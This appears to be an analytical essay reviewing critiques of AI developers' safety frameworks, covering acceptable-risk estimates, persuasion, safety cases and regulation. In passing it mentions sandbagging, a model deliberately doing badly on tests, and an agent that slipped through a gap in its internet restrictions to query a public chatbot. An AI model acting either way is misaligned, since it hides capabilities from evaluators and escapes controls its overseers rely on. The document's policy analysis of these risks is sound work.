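*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews frameworks from five companies, the latest from March 2025. The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though in their own names, and they believe that building superhuman AI would most likely end in disaster. They object that no company stated how much risk it would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. The companies identified particular dangers and guarded against them, but didn't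 estimate the total risk. They argue that blocking 99 per cent of the ways in may still fail 99 per cent of the time against an opponent that searches for gaps.

They also inserted words they thought the companies had left out. For example, they added "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that a safety standard was appropriate for all its current models. In terms of the formula above, Anthropic had treated x as zero.

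OpenAI replaced the reviewed framework in 2025, but the objection about acceptable risk still applies because the new framework's goal, to "sufficiently minimize" risk, has no number attached. The European Code partly meets the objection. Signatories must estimate each systemic risk and judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but they may do both in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's risk reports could meet the objection more fully if they gave an estimate of total risk and its uncertainty.

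Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic left the risk from highly persuasive models out of its 2025 policy because the risk wasn't well enough understood. Yet in the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Poor understanding justifies a wide estimate of a risk but doesn't show that the risk is small. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and deals with it through rules on how people may use its products. The European Code has since made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must examine.

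OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the risks the company tracks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. This is a sensible way to direct limited effort, but a severe danger may have no threshold simply because nobody can test for it yet. OpenAI assigns several such dangers to research, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging deserves priority because it could make the test results for all the tracked risks look reassuring.

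The research organisation METR has drafted a model framework, based on the Code, that addresses part of this problem. It includes safety margins and open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour (METR, 2025).

Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing a total because an honest figure would alarm investors and politicians. Companies do have that incentive, but it doesn't show what the figure would be, and a shortage of good data could also explain why they don't publish one. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding should produce a wide range rather than no estimate. This is persuasive where the developer has the burden of proof. If a developer must show that a risk is below one in 10,000 and its honest range runs from one in a million to one in a hundred, it has failed to do so, and the regulator can refuse without a more precise estimate.

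### Borrowed methods and borrowed words

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance in York, object to how AI researchers use safety cases. The usual reason for adopting safety cases is that they have worked in hazardous industries, but this holds only if the methods that made them work are adopted too. In those industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and revise it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Most work on AI safety cases instead concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release.

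OpenAI's decision to require safety cases and evidence of good behaviour during training partly addresses this. Feakins and colleagues would also want a record of earlier choices, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. A reviewer can look for signs of this by asking which design changes the safety case led to. If there were none, the company probably wrote it too late.

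Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the frameworks they examined mentioned guards or several independent layers of defence. They compared the companies' approach, which was to adjust the model itself, to a fox guarding the henhouse. This criticism no longer applies to OpenAI, whose isolated training environments and network barriers are guards outside the model. In September, however, an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

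They are still right on the wider point that the hazards lie in the surroundings where people use a system. This is why the US aviation authority certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. OpenAI can cut a model off from the internet during training, but a customer may want it to browse, send emails and run code. As access widens, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the product. The retailer can't use OpenAI's safety case as its own because OpenAI doesn't know how the retailer's payment software works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through representative applications in detail, which would at least give customers like the retailer a starting point.

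Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", or keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. One example is a definition from Google DeepMind in which developers use a safety case to set a target for robustness. Traditionally, society's tolerance for risk determines the target, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case can choose one that the system already meets.

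The company's usage is more mixed than this example suggests. Under its February 2025 framework, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, a model goes on general release only after a corporate body finds the safety case adequate. This is close to the traditional meaning of "safety case", except that the company judges its own case. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that companies promise to prevent "catastrophe" without defining it. California's law now defines it by the size of the harm, but still doesn't specify a probability.

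Their concern that engineers could mistake the new terms for the old ones is reasonable. A defence official who reads "safety case" may assume that someone has analysed the hazards of a particular weapon system, when it covers only what a general-purpose model can do. Touzet and colleagues complain that safety cases leave out scenarios and likelihoods. This is true of many AI safety cases, but Khlaaf and Myers West consider hazard analysis an essential part of a proper one. All of them want that analysis done, so they disagree largely about the name.

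Some developers now ask for outside rules. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as wanting shared definitions of good evidence and agreed minimum standards for safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could define state-of-the-art risk modelling, which would make the European Code clearer. But if the three companies also decided how much risk may remain, the people who bear that risk would still have no say in the decision.
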